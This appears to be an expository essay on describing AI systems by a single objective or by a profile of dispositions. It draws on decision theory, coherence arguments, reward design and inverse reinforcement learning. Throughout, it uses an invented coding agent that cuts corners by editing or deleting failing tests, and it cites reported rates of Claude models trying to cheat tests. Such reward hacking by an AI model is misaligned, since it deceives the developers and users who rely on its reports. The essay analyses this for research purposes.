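# Describing AI systems by many behavioural dispositions or by a single objective

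## What counts as an objective and what counts as a disposition

People who build, test or regulate AI systems commonly describe how those systems behave in two ways. One is to name a single quantity that the system is supposed to maximise, such as a score, a reward or a utility. This practice comes from economics, decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does. The other is to measure many separate tendencies, such as how often a system flatters, takes risks, deceives or defers, and report them together as a profile, much as psychologists do with people. Anthropic (2026) published a profile of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, covering, among other things, honesty, user wellbeing, reward hacking (obtaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend) and the model's recognition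 that it is being tested.

In an invented example, two engineers describe the same coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and tests a software project until it reports that the job is finished. One writes "it maximises tests passed". The other writes "it cuts corners in 12% of hard tasks, rarely deceives, and often over-promises". Whether these descriptions conflict depends on what each engineer means, and the word "objective" in particular has at least four meanings.

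### Four meanings of "objective"

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the system to raise or lower. Suppose that for the coding agent it is the average score over a large collection of programming tasks. The reward function is the rule that scores each attempt, in this case 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two. Each step earns a reward R, and the return G is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted if the designers choose. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected return, J(θ) = E[G]. A new mix of tasks therefore changes J but not the reward function.

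Developers also add terms of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, applied a length penalty to scores from a ready-made reward model and trained on the result. The penalty lowered the score of an over-long answer only if that score was positive. One could count the penalty as part of the reward, but then different engineers would give different answers about what the reward was.

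A utility function, in the sense used here, is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer infers from a trained agent's choices. The observer gives the agent options, such as a quick patch that passes the visible tests and a slower one that also passes tests the agent cannot see, and looks for a ranking under which the agent's choices maximise expected value. Such a ranking exists only if the choices meet certain consistency conditions, which theorems of decision theory specify. The ranking need not match anything in training. The best fit might be the number of tests passed minus a penalty for every file the agent touches, even if training never penalised touching files. A good fit also does not show that the agent computes these values.

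An internal goal is an outcome that the trained system itself represents and chooses actions to bring about. The coding agent might represent its goal as working software, a passing test report, or a high score from whatever process grades its work. Researchers use the term reward-seeking for behaviour based on beliefs about that process. The agent might also represent no such outcome and simply produce edits like the ones that earned reward before. As long as the tests are good, all of these possibilities lead to much the same edits, so we can't tell from the training score which one is true.

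Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses an old version of this problem from the philosopher Scheffler. A cat crouches at a mousehole, but no mouse appears. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits other goals, and the cat would go after a bowl of cream too if one turned up. The agent's goal would be easier to identify in a project where deleting a failing test is easier than repairing the code. An agent with the goal of a passing report would delete the test, while one with the goal of working software would not. "It maximises tests passed" may therefore be a false description of the agent even if it fairly describes the training.

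### Which objective is in force at each stage of training

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Yang and colleagues treat the model as a policy, which is a mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The same policy goes through several stages of training, each with its own objective.

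In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the sum of log P(next token | tokens so far) over a huge body of text. Each term is the log-probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum concerns tests or users only to the extent that the text does. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same formula to a curated set of instructions with good responses, but counts only the response tokens. Up to this point, the coding agent has had a training objective, first prediction and then imitation, but no reward function.

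Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) introduces one. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better. Engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

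Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards answers with high scores. In statistical terms, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the engineers infer a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ between people. So the objective is a high score from the reward model, which estimates human approval and can be wrong. The reward may be further removed from human judgement than the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" suggests. The Rufus-Air team trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons, but did not use the human labels. Every reward came from an existing open reward model.

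Engineers can do without a reward model when a program can check the result. In mathematics, the reward can be 1 when the final answer matches the known one. In coding, it can be 1 when the code passes its unit tests, which are small programs that check its behaviour. The model typically receives a reward only after completing an attempt, and the objective is the expected value of that reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers working on such tasks often skip preference tuning and go straight from a fine-tuned model to reinforcement learning. Preference tuning can also come last. The Rufus-Air team ran RLHF after its other stages to improve open-ended answers that no program could check, and released the resulting model.

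"Tests passed" was therefore the invented coding agent's training objective during only one stage. Earlier stages had adjusted the same parameters to predict text, to imitate good responses and perhaps to score highly with a reward model, and the later training modified the result without starting afresh. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed and no training objective applies, so the agent's behaviour comes from the policy that training produced.

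### Dispositions, capabilities and single acts

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Papers on measurement often call it a propensity. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) states the simplest analysis, that something has a disposition to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response were it to undergo the stimulus. His examples are a fragile thing and an irascible man. Lewis thinks the analysis is false because of cases of interference like those below, but it correctly relates a condition to the behaviour that would follow.

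Language models rarely behave in an all-or-nothing way, so a definition based on proportions suits them better. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases of C (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). "Cuts corners in 12% of hard tasks" has this form. Developers get such figures from batteries, sets of tests each aimed at one disposition.

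Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that a fragile vase may never break. Likewise, an agent given only easy work could go a year without cutting a corner and still have the tendency, so the 12% is not a record of how often the agent cuts corners in practice. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also distinguish the strength of a disposition, the probability that the behaviour appears under the relevant conditions, from its robustness, the range of conditions under which it appears. A dog that sits almost every time its master tells it to, but ignores everybody else, has a strong disposition that is not robust. In these terms, the 12% measures strength, and one would have to test the agent in other programming languages, or with instructions that ask for care, to learn how robust the tendency is.

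According to second-hand figures from the technology site All Things How, Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.7 both tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks with no honest solution. When an added instruction told them not to, Opus 4.6 still tried 37.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 tried 12.5% of the time. A profile that included only the default rate would not show this difference.

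One act shows little about a tendency. If an agent does something with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) applies this formula to correct answers, but it also holds for lies. An agent with a 1% chance of deceiving on each task has a 63% chance of deceiving at least once in 100 tasks.

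A clean record is weak evidence too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that if something never happens in K attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/K, or 2.3% for 128 attempts. Someone who ran the coding agent 128 times and saw no deception could in good faith write "rarely deceives" about an agent that deceives in one task out of fifty.

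A capability is what a system can do when it tries, as opposed to what it tends to do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define it in roughly those terms, saying that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to leave open whether models are agents. The coding agent may be quite able to write a convincing false report but hardly ever write one. Papers differ on how reliable the success must be. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* requires only a small probability of success on a single attempt, with a threshold typically between 0.1% and 1%, whereas *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* requires a margin wide enough to exclude lucky guesses.

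In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point to another difference. More of a capability consistently helps, while too much or too little of a propensity can hurt. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. An over-cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so a system between the two does best by taking the second. A profile of dispositions is therefore a poor way to rank systems, since a higher score on a disposition is not necessarily better or worse.

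### Masking

The simple conditional analysis fails when something interferes. A carefully packed glass would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask, because it blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage without changing the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes masks from finks and mimics. A fink adds or removes the disposition at the moment of the stimulus. An example is a device that makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A mimic produces the behaviour without the disposition. For example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if someone struck it near a person who hates the sound, that person would tear it apart.

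All of these have counterparts in software. Suppose the coding agent tends to edit failing tests, and its owner makes the test files read-only. This masks the tendency but doesn't remove it, so it can reappear when somebody runs the agent in a project without that protection. If the owner instead swaps in differently trained parameters whenever a hard task arrives, the swap is a fink. An agent that reports success because a broken test program printed "pass" only mimics deception.

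Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, deny that the packed glass has a disposition to break when struck. They say it has a disposition to break when struck without the packing. An engineer does not need to settle this, because both sides expect the glass to break if it is struck after the packing is removed. Either view also gives a reason to state the conditions of a measurement, including those that nobody varied.

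Which dispositions a system has depends on what one counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and treat everything around these, such as the sampling method, hidden instructions and content filters, as background conditions, though they call this choice largely conventional. On their convention, a filter can mask a disposition that the model still has. A customer who counts the filter as part of the product would say instead that the product lacks the disposition.

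### Four tests of a description

A description of either kind is useful if it is short, predicts behaviour in situations that nobody used to construct it, lets people work out what will change if they alter the system, and could be shown to be wrong.

An objective has the advantage of being shorter than a profile, which grows with every new kind of situation and at the extreme lists everything the agent has done. But an objective that needs a string of exceptions (pass the tests, except in unfamiliar languages or when the user seems to be in a hurry) amounts to a profile.

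The two descriptions lead to different predictions about a project whose faulty tests pass broken code. If "maximises tests passed" names an internal goal, we should expect the agent to exploit the fault wherever it finds it. Based on the profile, we would expect it to cut corners in about 12% of hard tasks, assuming this project resembles the ones originally measured, which may well be doubtful.

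If the developers then retrain the agent with hidden tests, someone who thinks it has that objective can infer that corner-cutting should fall where the hidden tests detect it and persist elsewhere. Someone who has only the three separate percentages can't infer this without evidence about what causes them. Kasirzadeh and McGeer regard dispositions as markers of underlying features that cause the behaviour, as molecular structure does for a vase, but they concede that the causal account is far from complete even for a dog that sits on command.

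An observer who may choose any utility function can fit one to any record of behaviour, if only by giving the highest value to exactly what the agent did, so no behaviour can refute the claim that the agent maximises some utility function. Someone describing dispositions can also avoid refutation, by adding a condition after each failed prediction. Tugby describes the eventual result as a claim that an outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is trivially true. To make either kind of claim testable, the observer can fix the utility function or the conditions before looking at the behaviour.

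Both kinds of description can also be true of one system. In a tradition that Tugby reviews, a system is goal-directed if it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and compensates for disturbances along the way. He explores the idea that this goal-directedness is itself a disposition. A coding agent would qualify if it reached a passing report across many projects, repairing the code where that was easy and editing the tests where it was not. Its 12% would then be the share of hard tasks in which editing the tests was easier, and anyone who knew the goal could predict which tasks those were. But the 12% might equally come from habits the model picked up in pretraining from text where careless code is common. In that case, it would cut corners at much the same rate in projects without tests.

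## When one utility function can represent an agent's choices

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's choices must meet for a utility function to describe them. Most later claims that a rational or capable agent must maximise something start from their theorem.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the invented coding agent can end a task with working software, an honest report that it failed, or a faked pass. A 60% chance of working software and a 40% chance of a faked pass is one lottery, and the certainty of an honest report is another. The agent's preferences between lotteries must satisfy four axioms, for which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give short motivations:

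- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is different from having no preference at all, as someone might have none between justice and mercy.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which the agent prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
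- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

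The continuity axiom also provides a way to measure the utilities. Suppose the agent likes working software best and a faked pass least. An observer can assign these utilities of 1 and 0, then vary the odds until the agent is indifferent between an honest report and a gamble on the other two. If that happens at a 70% chance of working software, the honest report has a utility of 0.7. The observer can then predict untested choices. For example, the agent should prefer a 40% chance of working software to a 50% chance of an honest report, with a faked pass otherwise in both cases, because 0.4 is more than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The theorem's main attraction for someone who wants a short description of an agent is that three numbers cover an unlimited number of gambles.

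The numbers are fixed except for their scale and zero point. Multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding any constant leaves every choice the same, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Utilities of 15, 12 and 5 describe this agent as well as 1, 0.7 and 0 do. So we can't conclude from the first set that the agent values working software three times as much as a faked pass, or compare the strength of its preferences with another agent's. The ratios between differences stay the same, so the honest report is 70% of the way from the worst outcome to the best on both scales.

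The theorem also does not show that the agent calculates with these numbers, since an agent that looked up every answer in a table would satisfy the axioms if the entries were consistent with one another. Advice to maximise expected utility is redundant, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so, and one that violates them has no such function to maximise.

Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky showed that human choices often depart from this model. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have a goal without pursuing it well, so their goals might satisfy the axioms even if their behaviour doesn't. This is a reasonable defence for a designer who is writing down a goal, but it doesn't help an observer who can see only the behaviour.

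### A money pump

The usual reason for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can be expensive. Suppose an agent rents servers for its owner. It prefers provider X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and will pay $1 each time to switch to the one it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would require u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X).

The agent starts with X and $100. A broker offers it Z in return for X and $1, then Y for Z and $1, then X for Y and $1. The agent accepts every offer because it prefers each trade to keeping what it has, and it ends up with X and $97. After 33 rounds it has X and $1.

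The money pump requires more than cyclic preferences. A broker must know about them. The agent must consider each offer without looking ahead, since otherwise it could refuse the first offer and keep both its preferences and its money. The agent must also care only about the provider and the money, because if it enjoyed switching, its $99 would have bought something it valued.

### The coherence argument

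Writers on AI risk have used money pumps to predict what highly capable AI systems will be like. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes both "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" by Eliezer Yudkowsky and "There are no coherence theorems" by Dan H and Elliott Thornley. Stated as a series of steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent whose choices do not fit a utility function will accept some series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
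2. The agent, its developers or its competitors will put an end to such losses.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore choose as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility is pursuing a goal.

If the argument works, it gives us a reason to describe advanced systems by a single objective even before anyone has built them. Many researchers already describe failures this way. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they typically treat deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, as a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one people intended.

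Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent without a utility function violates at least one axiom, but their theorem does not address losses. Someone has to show separately that violating each axiom leads to a loss, and this is especially hard for completeness.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a fast program and a secure one but isn't indifferent either. We can tell the difference by offering $1 with the fast program. An indifferent agent would now choose the fast program, while this agent still has no preference. If it starts with the fast program and the $1, it may swap them for the secure program. It may then swap the secure program for the fast one without the dollar, which leaves it $1 worse off.

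The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Because it gave up the fast program plus $1, it refuses the fast program alone and keeps the secure one. It avoids the loss even though its preferences are still incomplete.

Such an agent's choices depend on what it gave up earlier as well as on what it can have now. After the first swap it acts as though the secure program were better, and a defender of the argument could say that it has in effect completed its preferences. But an agent that never had the extra dollar might well take the fast program at the same point. No ranking of programs and dollars alone reproduces these choices, so although the agent acts consistently, it doesn't act as the theorem describes.

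The second step is a prediction about what people and agents will do, and it could easily be wrong in particular cases. Nobody is likely to correct a loss that is small or rare. People can also stop a loss without making the agent's preferences consistent. For example, the owner of the server-renting agent might limit it to one switch a month.

Defenders reply that training can correct inconsistent choices without any broker. If developers grade an agent on its results at the end of a long task, an agent that goes round in circles wastes time and gets a lower grade, so training will favour agents that don't. This seems right and is probably the best support for the second step. But the conclusion then depends on how developers train a system, and it gives much less reason to expect consistency in choices that never affected a grade.

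### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Rohin Shah's objection concerns the last step, from maximising expected utility to pursuing a goal. It relies on the point, which others had made before him, that some utility function fits any behaviour. Take any policy π that always does the same thing in the same situation, and let a history be the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. Define

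U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π would have taken, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum, and any departure from π gives 0. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature is a perfect maximiser of a function that gives 1 for whatever it does in each situation. The function must score the whole history at once, because if it gave a point for each correct twitch, the creature might do better by making one wrong twitch that led to more opportunities for correct ones.

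The agent exploited by the money pump also perfectly maximises a utility function, one that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes all 99 trades. So anyone who uses a money pump to show that an agent is irrational is assuming something about what the agent could reasonably want.

The construction works less well for random behaviour, which matters for language models because they normally sample their words. If every history the model might produce is given a utility of 1, the model gets the maximum, but so does a model that always produces the same one of those histories. A random mixture of actions never has a higher expected utility than the best action in the mixture, so an agent that maximises expected utility can randomise only between equally good actions. If the coding agent cuts corners in 12% of hard tasks by chance rather than because the tasks differ, no utility function of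 this kind can explain why the figure is 12% and not 50%.

A utility function can be constructed to fit any behaviour, but the usual reply is that such a function merely lists the behaviour in another form. On this view, a utility function is informative only if it is much simpler than the behaviour and ranks a restricted set of outcomes. Suppose that at each of 20 steps an agent sees one of two signals and takes one of two actions. A policy must specify an action for each of the 2,097,150 sequences of signals the agent might have seen so far. An arbitrary policy therefore needs that many entries, and so does a utility function made to fit it. By contrast, the utility function "one point for each action that matches the latest signal" takes one line and determines every entry in the policy.

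*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, restricts which outcomes can have value. It assumes that each action's result is certain and that only the state of the world at some final time has value. Behaviour can then conflict with the claim that an agent maximises something. Suppose the coding agent could finish either of two projects with all tests passing or with some failing, and the final state includes only whether all the tests pass. It makes them all pass in one project and leaves some failing in the other. The first choice is optimal only if passing is at least as valuable as failing, and the second only if failing is at least as valuable as passing, so the two must have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell note that if all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal and the description is trivial.

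A definition of outcomes can be too restrictive. A customer may care whether the agent lied or read private files along the way, and a ranking of final states can reflect this only if those states contain a record of it. A ranking of entire histories can include everything, but some ranking of this kind fits any behaviour. The theorem doesn't determine how much of the history to include, so the person describing the agent has to decide.

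The triviality objection therefore does not refute a weaker version of the coherence argument. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that there is still a pressure in that direction. That pressure could be weak, or other pressures could cancel it, so its strength has to be measured. The same is true of arguments that advanced systems will seek power, which also need the assumption that a system cares about results in the world rather than its own movements.

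### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is reinforcement learning's version of the claim that one quantity is enough. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis as a way of organising thought about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis before it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

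Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, a utility function over histories represents them. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the final utility. But such a reward may depend on the whole history, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

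Reward functions in practice are usually Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the latest step. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different futures. The step must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that doesn't depend on what the futures are. The value of step t followed by history h is then

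u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If future A is worth 10 and future B is worth 4, then a step with a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9 is worth 8 when followed by A and 2.6 when followed by B. The difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4. The axiom rules out a step that reverses which future is better.

Many ordinary requests contain such a reversal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent passes through both states whatever it does. Let a₁ and a₂ be what the two actions contribute to its total reward in the first state, and b₁ and b₂ what they contribute in the second. The two acceptable patterns together earn (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁), and the two unacceptable ones earn (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂). These sums are equal, so the acceptable patterns can't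 both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

If we swap the names of the actions in the second state, this becomes a request for consistency. For example, a developer might want the coding agent to indent two files the same way, with either tabs or spaces. No Markov reward can express that preference if the agent's state is only the file it is working on. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction.

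Abel and colleagues randomly generated tasks for small environments, defining each task as a set of acceptable policies. They generated 200 tasks for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of them. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments but not by the same reward in both, so a designer who does not know where an agent will work may be unable to write a reward for the task.

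The problem with the two files goes away if the state records how the agent indented the first one. The reward is still a single number, so the problem comes from restricting the reward to the latest step, not from using one number. But the more of the past a reward may depend on, the closer the reward hypothesis comes to the claim that some utility function over histories fits any policy. Abel and colleagues also doubt that an agent could learn well from rewards that depend on long histories, because the number of possible histories grows so fast.

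In another of their examples, two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that the agent never reaches. They produce the same histories, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues accept this result because they assume that a preference between policies must come from a difference in what happens. A developer might reasonably disagree. She could want an agent that would leave the tests alone if it had permission to delete them, even if it never gets permission. That is a preference about a disposition, and to test for it she would have to put the agent in that state.

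### One number or several

Designers often want several things at once, and they can combine these aims by maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that this can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a developer wants as many tests passed as possible, provided the average cost is no more than $10 per project. Method A passes 60 tests for $10 and method B passes 90 for $14, so the developer chooses A. Method C passes 50 for $4. If the developer uses C on half of the projects, combining it with A gives an average of 55 tests for $7, while combining it with B gives 70 for $9. Both combinations are within the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with B. Limiting the average cost is reasonable, but it has led the developer to reverse a preference after mixing both options with the same third one, which independence forbids.

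In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. The reward hypothesis is about what goals are, while this bolder claim is about where abilities such as perception and language come from. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept this claim for learning and imitation but object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. They would use a vector, with a separate number for each objective.

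Silver and his co-authors had anticipated part of this, noting that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three designs score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme designs always scores at least 5, so the compromise, which scores 4, never wins. It would win if the scores were multiplied instead. The product is also a single number, so this example is an argument against adding up objectives, not against having one utility function.

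No ordinary utility function can represent strict priorities over all lotteries. If any gain in safety matters more than any gain in speed, the preferences violate continuity. A large weight on safety only approximates the priority. With a weight of 101 on safety and 1 on speed, an agent would still accept a 0.5% chance of losing one point of safety in return for one point of speed, because the expected loss is 0.505 and the gain is 1. It's debatable whether anybody has such strict priorities, because a person who did would never accept even the tiniest risk for convenience.

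Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping objectives separate makes it easier for an agent to adapt when priorities change. A self-driving car might learn from a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designers have to change the reward and train the car again. A car that had learned about each objective separately, and had worked out good policies for different weights, could switch policies at once. One utility function may describe this second car well at any moment. But to predict what it will do after the price of fuel changes, an observer would need to know the separate objectives and how the car adjusts their weights.

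## Inferring an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's objective from a record of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with observed behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Ng and Russell thought this could help machines learn tasks from demonstrations and help scientists find out what natural systems optimise.

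A reward function may still apply in situations where the policy it explains does not. For example, when a bridge closes, a list of a taxi driver's usual turns isn't enough to predict what she will do, but someone who knows that she wants to save time can guess.

### Many rewards for one policy

Behaviour never determines a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it always fits the observed behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward and makes the calculation efficient, but they offered it only as a heuristic, and an agent's real reward may not be the one with the largest margin.

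A less obvious ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this amount to the reward for every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. The agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and loses it on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, the additions cancel over a whole episode, apart from the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The course notes *Inverse RL* derive the same result for each state separately. Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

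Suppose a robot has three states: empty-handed, holding a parcel and off duty. When empty-handed, it can sweep the floor, which ends its shift, or fetch a parcel. Once it holds a parcel, it can only deliver it, which also ends the shift. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees the robot fetch and deliver a parcel every day and considers two explanations.

| Action | Result | Delivery reward | Fetching reward |
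|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Off duty | 5 | 5 |
| Fetch | Holding a parcel | 0 | 9 |
| Deliver | Off duty | 10 | 0 |

Under the delivery reward, fetching and then delivering is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which beats 5 for sweeping. Shaping turns the delivery reward into the fetching reward if holding a parcel has a potential of 10 and the other states have 0. The reward for fetching rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for delivering falls by 10, to 0. The trip is again worth 9, so both rewards predict the same behaviour, and the observer can't tell them apart by watching the robot for longer.

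One day the depot is empty, and a robot that tries to fetch goes off duty without delivering anything. The robot would now sweep if it had the delivery reward, because fetching would earn it 0 points, but it would still go to the depot for its 9 points if it had the fetching reward.

The predictions differ because the observer attached the 9 points to the act of fetching. If she had attached them to the change from empty-handed to holding a parcel, a failed trip would earn nothing and the two rewards would again lead to the same predictions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward for actions is equivalent to a reward for changes of state only while the actions have the same results as before.

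Even a reward for changes of state can mislead if the robot starts to discount future rewards more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.4 and a full depot, a trip is worth only 4 under the delivery reward, so the robot should sweep. Under the fetching reward, the trip is still worth 9.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

To infer a reward, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how behaviour follows from the reward. Skalse and Abate analyse three common ones. In the simplest, the agent acts optimally. In another, called Boltzmann rationality, it takes better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that it takes action a in state s is

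P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum covers all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the return the agent could expect if it took a and acted optimally afterwards, and β controls how reliably it picks the better action. If two actions are worth 3 and 2, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, supposes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

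Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as people use the inferred reward in the environment where they inferred it. But the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new environment, which is a problem because a main reason for wanting a reward was to predict behaviour in new situations. An observer can narrow down the candidates by watching the agent in several environments, and in the invented case one visit to the empty depot would have been enough.

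The observer may also have the wrong behavioural model. She then infers a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour if her model were right. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to an error if every reward she could infer this way is close to the true one. They find that the three standard models are robust to some errors, but that a slightly wrong discount factor or a slightly wrong idea of where actions lead can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

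This could happen with the discount factor, for example. A reward 50 steps away counts for 0.5% of its value at a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and 7.7% at 0.95. An observer who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of 15 about how much the agent must value a reward that far away.

More realistic models can reduce such errors. For example, people seem to discount the future differently from how most of these methods assume, and some researchers have built this into their models. But Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, since building one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology.

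### When the agent's rationality is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why the behavioural model can't be learned from the same data as the reward without further assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, so she can already predict everything the agent will do and further observation can't help her.

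Any reward can explain the policy π, because some planner ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Three explanations are especially simple. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 for the action π takes in each state and 0 for any other action.

- The agent is a perfect maximiser of R_π. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent is a perfect minimiser of −R_π. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
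- The agent has no preferences. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner follows π regardless.

Suppose the coding agent always edits a failing test. It might like editing tests and be very good at getting what it likes, it might hate editing tests and always do what it hates most, or it might want nothing and edit tests out of habit. All three explanations predict the same edits in every project.

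Even when a planner p and a reward R explain a policy sensibly, the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite explain it equally well. Suppose someone saves carefully but occasionally splurges. One explanation is that she wants a comfortable old age and has lapses. Another is that she wants to be poor and is nearly always mistaken about how to become poor.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the list are close to this minimum, because a few lines of code turn π into any of them, and they may well be simpler than any sensible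 explanation. A mirror image also takes only a few more lines than the original, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the agent wants something or its opposite.

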